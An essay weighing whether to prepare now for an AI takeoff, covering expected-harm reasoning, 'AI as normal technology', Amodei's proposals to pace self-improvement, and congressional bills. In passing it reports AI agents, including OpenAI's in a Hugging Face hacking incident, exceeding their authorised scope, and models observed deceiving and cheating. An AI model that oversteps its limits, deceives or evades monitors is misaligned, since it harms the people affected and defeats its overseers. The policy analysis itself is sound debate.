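Accepting one of these arguments for a long wait doesn't settle whether people should prepare for takeoff now. Someone who expects superintelligence in 20 years might want safety research to begin today because it could take that long, while someone who expects it in five might think present effort is useless because nobody knows what the system will look like. In interviews by Field and colleagues, many researchers had similarly mixed views. They worried about automated AI research but doubted that it would lead to explosive growth.

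People who would leave takeoff for later therefore need a further argument, that work done now would achieve little or would do harm.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of this argument in 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has landed there yet, so the problem is remote, and anyone who tried to solve it today would know too little about life on Mars to be of much use.

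Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the right time to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy used the wrong problem. AI companies are trying to build human-level AI, so a closer comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

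Russell compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. The asteroid has a known arrival date, and engineers know roughly what they would have to deflect, but nobody knows when superintelligence might arrive or what form it would take. Not knowing the date is still a poor reason to wait, since superintelligence could arrive earlier than expected as well as later.

### When does waiting cost more than acting?

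The answer depends on how likely takeoff is and how long preparation takes. Suppose takeoff has probability *p* of happening within three years and, if it happens, is equally likely to come at any point in that period. Preparations take *T* years and prevent 100 units of harm if people finish them before takeoff, but none otherwise. Clear warning signs appear six months before takeoff.

A government that can prepare in less than six months loses nothing by waiting for the warning. If preparation takes longer, waiting always fails. Starting today succeeds if takeoff comes after the work is finished, which happens in a share (3 − *T*)/3 of the cases. For values of *T* between six months and three years, the expected harm that an early start prevents is therefore

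100 × *p* × (3 − *T*)/3

| Time to prepare | 3% chance of takeoff | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 2 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 2 years | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 3 years or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose starting now loses 5 units more than waiting, counting money, delayed products and wasted work. Starting now is then worthwhile wherever the table shows more than 5. The chance of takeoff must be above 7.5% for a one-year preparation and above 15% for a two-year one, because more of the possible takeoffs would come before the longer work was finished.

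The table shows zero for a three-month preparation because it can start after the warning and still finish in time. It also shows zero for a three-year preparation, which would finish too late even if it began today. Only slowing AI development would help in that case, if takeoff came in this period. If a slowdown delayed every possible takeoff by a year, a two-year preparation would be ready for two-thirds of them instead of one-third.

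Forecasts of AGI can give a rough idea of *p*. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039, or a little under 5% over three years if the risk is spread evenly. At that probability, a one-year preparation prevents about 3 units of harm, so a measure costing 1 unit passes the test but an expensive one fails. Buck Shlegeris, who gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a single year, would find even expensive measures worthwhile.

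A 5% chance of a permanent catastrophe carries an expected loss far larger than any research budget. Research and planning are therefore justified even at quite low probabilities, whereas a ban on most AI development requires much more confidence that the danger is real. Fist and Khan recommend a similar approach in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They want the government to take "low-regret" steps now, meaning policies that would do little damage if the risk proved exaggerated.

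### Can anyone make an unbuilt system safe?

The example assumes that the preparations work. If today's research has only a one in ten chance of applying to the system that eventually takes off, every value in the table falls to a tenth. Some practitioners think the chance is even lower, because engineers make a product safe by testing it and fixing what fails, and nobody can test a superintelligence.

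Dario Amodei used to hold a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment (how well their goals matched what people intended) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

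He thinks current models have changed this, because researchers can now observe deception and cheating directly. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists how he would use the time. Companies would fix weaknesses in monitoring and in the isolated environments where they run agents. They would also study alignment, work on interpretability (trying to see what happens inside a model), and develop tests that a capable model can't evade.

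The objection was therefore much stronger in 2015 than it is now, though it still applies to systems that differ greatly from today's. It also applies less to law than to engineering, because a government can require companies to report incidents or admit inspectors without knowing how the next model will work.

Laws take a long time to prepare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. After a legislature passes a law, someone still has to hire inspectors and write the detailed rules. If this takes two years, a government that waits for an unmistakable warning will probably act too late.

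### Does takeoff distract from present harms?

Critics also object that concern about takeoff takes money and attention from harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes or lost jobs. Lawmakers have limited time, so the two do compete. But someone who wants action on these harms has no reason to oppose all regulation of AI. A legal review in Jotwell points out that the case for treating AI as a normal technology doesn't extend to laws against present harms.

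Work on the two sets of problems also overlaps. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. During that time, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Those fixes make it harder for thieves to break in today and would make it harder for a future AI system to escape. There is less overlap for harms such as job losses, which better security doesn't prevent.

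In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that debate about AI should centre on self-improvement and takeoff. He nevertheless sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses, and notes that it can already design viruses not found in nature. If such a catastrophe needs only a capable biology model and one malicious person, controlling access to laboratories may be more urgent than watching for a takeoff. The speed of progress would still matter, because faster progress leaves less time to secure the laboratories.

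### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for concentrating on AI's effects in society. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they reject fast takeoff.

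"AI as Normal Technology" separates several stages of progress. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, and people and businesses adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the paper predicts that the economic and social transformation will take decades even if the methods improve quickly. It presents this as the most likely course rather than a certainty.

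In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduce the thesis to the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that people can intervene at many points between an advance in capability and its effects on society. They therefore worry less about how fast models improve, and say they would still worry less if AI began to improve itself. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, such as needing someone's permission to move money or run a factory, so the system can't remove them by redesigning itself.

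They recommend resilience, the ability to adapt quickly to unforeseen harms, instead of trying to predict and prevent every harm. A hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Resilience doesn't require accurate forecasts of AI's social effects, which are hard to predict. They note that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology proved remarkably accurate, while his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

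*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show they will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies.

Hospitals and banks adopt technology slowly, but this does not slow an AI company that uses its own model as soon as it is ready. Anthropic, for example, is rapidly increasing its use of Claude in its own research. If the main danger comes from this internal use, people have fewer opportunities to intervene than the essay suggests, and one company controls most of them.

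Warning may also come late, because outsiders can't easily see what happens inside these companies. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledging that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress. A plan to fix problems as they appear depends on someone noticing them, and METR has found that one public report understated how fast a company was moving. In the example above, hidden progress shortens the warning, which makes waiting riskier. Rules that require disclosure can give more warning, and they fit a policy of resilience.

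In September 2026, Narayanan applied his framework to Anthropic's automation figures and saw no sign of an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep handling the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define, even if AI performs every task that people can specify. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. "Full RSI", in which no such points of human oversight remain, could remove that control. Narayanan considers it a better and more practical target for regulation than superintelligence or the computing power used in training. He supports preparing a rule against full RSI, although he doesn't think it is close.

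### Amodei's call to slow down

Much of the 2026 debate was about how far to slow AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Amodei went further on 12 September and proposed that the industry slow down. He cited AI's growing part in building its successors and the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He argued that every leading company should treat that incident as its own, because agents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, had also exceeded their authorised scope, though less seriously.

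He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that each side complies.

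Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports support from Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, but saw no need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

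### Who gains from the alarm?

Several critics thought Amodei's proposal would mainly protect companies that were already ahead. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called an agreement among a few dominant companies a cartel. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, said that a company worried about superintelligence could agree not to build it. The week before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had accused AI companies of creating fear to sell security products.

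Self-interest is a good reason to examine the terms of a proposal, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Some of the terms Amodei later proposed would be inconvenient for Anthropic. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his rules would apply only to frontier companies and that regulators could block the training or release of a model. Amodei also opposes shielding compliant companies from liability. Even so, an agreed limit on progress could help whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

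Sacks' suggestion also has a weakness. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so even one that is sincerely concerned may prefer a rule that binds everyone.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion with those who want less regulation but reaches the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness, so he doesn't want the company that is winning the race, and was about to sell shares, to set the pace for everyone else. He favours public rules over voluntary agreements, but gives no reason to treat takeoff as a later problem.

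### Would early rules be bad rules?

Two proposals in Congress show why some people fear that alarm about AI will produce bad law. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and urged election candidates to "start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would use criminal penalties to prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

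The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version of the Sanders bill, which generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new federal department had enough staff and had written its safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields, or that can act in ways that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

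Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. Companies also often remove a dangerous behaviour by training the model further, so a literal ban on fine-tuning would block the repair unless the law made an exception.

These are good reasons to write a better bill, but they don't show that waiting would produce one. A legislature that acts during an emergency has less time to consult engineers or find flaws in its definitions. Reporting and inspection rules are also easier to undo than a criminal ban if the danger turns out smaller than feared.

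By early December, the Sanders bill was still in committee in both chambers, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the midterm elections. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, and Trump's administration has ruled out mandatory licences for new models.

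### Ball's case against restricting the use of AI in AI research

Dean Ball published his argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November. He takes self-improvement seriously and supports laws that would keep people in actual control of AI development worldwide. But he objects to laws that would ban the ordinary use of AI as a tool for making better AI, which he calls weak recursion. He works at OpenAI, which such a ban would affect directly, though he says the views are his own.

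He accepts that this process could make leading models much more dangerous over the next year or so. In response, he would require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators, disclose cases in which they lost control of a system, maintain strong cybersecurity and undergo safety audits. He thinks a ban goes too far for two main reasons:

- The capabilities that create the risks also bring benefits. A model that is good at biology could help create a dangerous virus or a new treatment, and a model that finds a software flaw has found something that hostile governments may already know about.
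- Safety work relies on AI. Companies use models to monitor agents, strengthen their security and study how other models work, so a ban could make it harder to control the systems that already exist.

If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* makes the opposite case. It argues that a single paper in 2017 made today's language models practical, and that further discoveries might eventually let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments could then no longer prevent superintelligence by controlling a few large data centres. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, so by this argument regulation would come too late if governments waited until the danger was obvious.

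Lawmakers could address Ball's point about safety by exempting safety research, but the exemption would be hard to police because, as he observes, some of this research also improves capabilities. A company could describe almost any reliability work as safety research.

Ball's position needs a way to tell when human control has become a formality. At Anthropic, for instance, people already read only a tiny fraction of the agent transcripts that automated monitors flag. A laboratory could gradually lose practical control without anyone deciding to hand it over. The evaluators and audits that Ball supports might detect this, but that would help only if someone had the authority to act on the findings.

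### How long a delay?

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would go further than Ball's. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His law would instead slow the self-improvement loop. A much more capable model could not help develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

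Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment, a 14-day wait after it finishes training each model that advances the frontier. If each generation needs the previous one's help, a 90-day wait limits the loop to about four generations a year, however fast the research becomes, and a 14-day wait limits it to about 26. The rule would therefore have little effect while each generation takes many months, but it would limit the extreme acceleration that requires ever shorter cycles. Companies could continue their research with older models during the wait.

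The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that superintelligence might need six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waiting periods would add up to only 12 weeks.

Amodei believes that with the right choices, people can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project that learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The project favors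 pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that the offer is serious, and then trying to negotiate. If that fails and China seems determined to race, the project favors resuming development as slowly as possible without falling behind.
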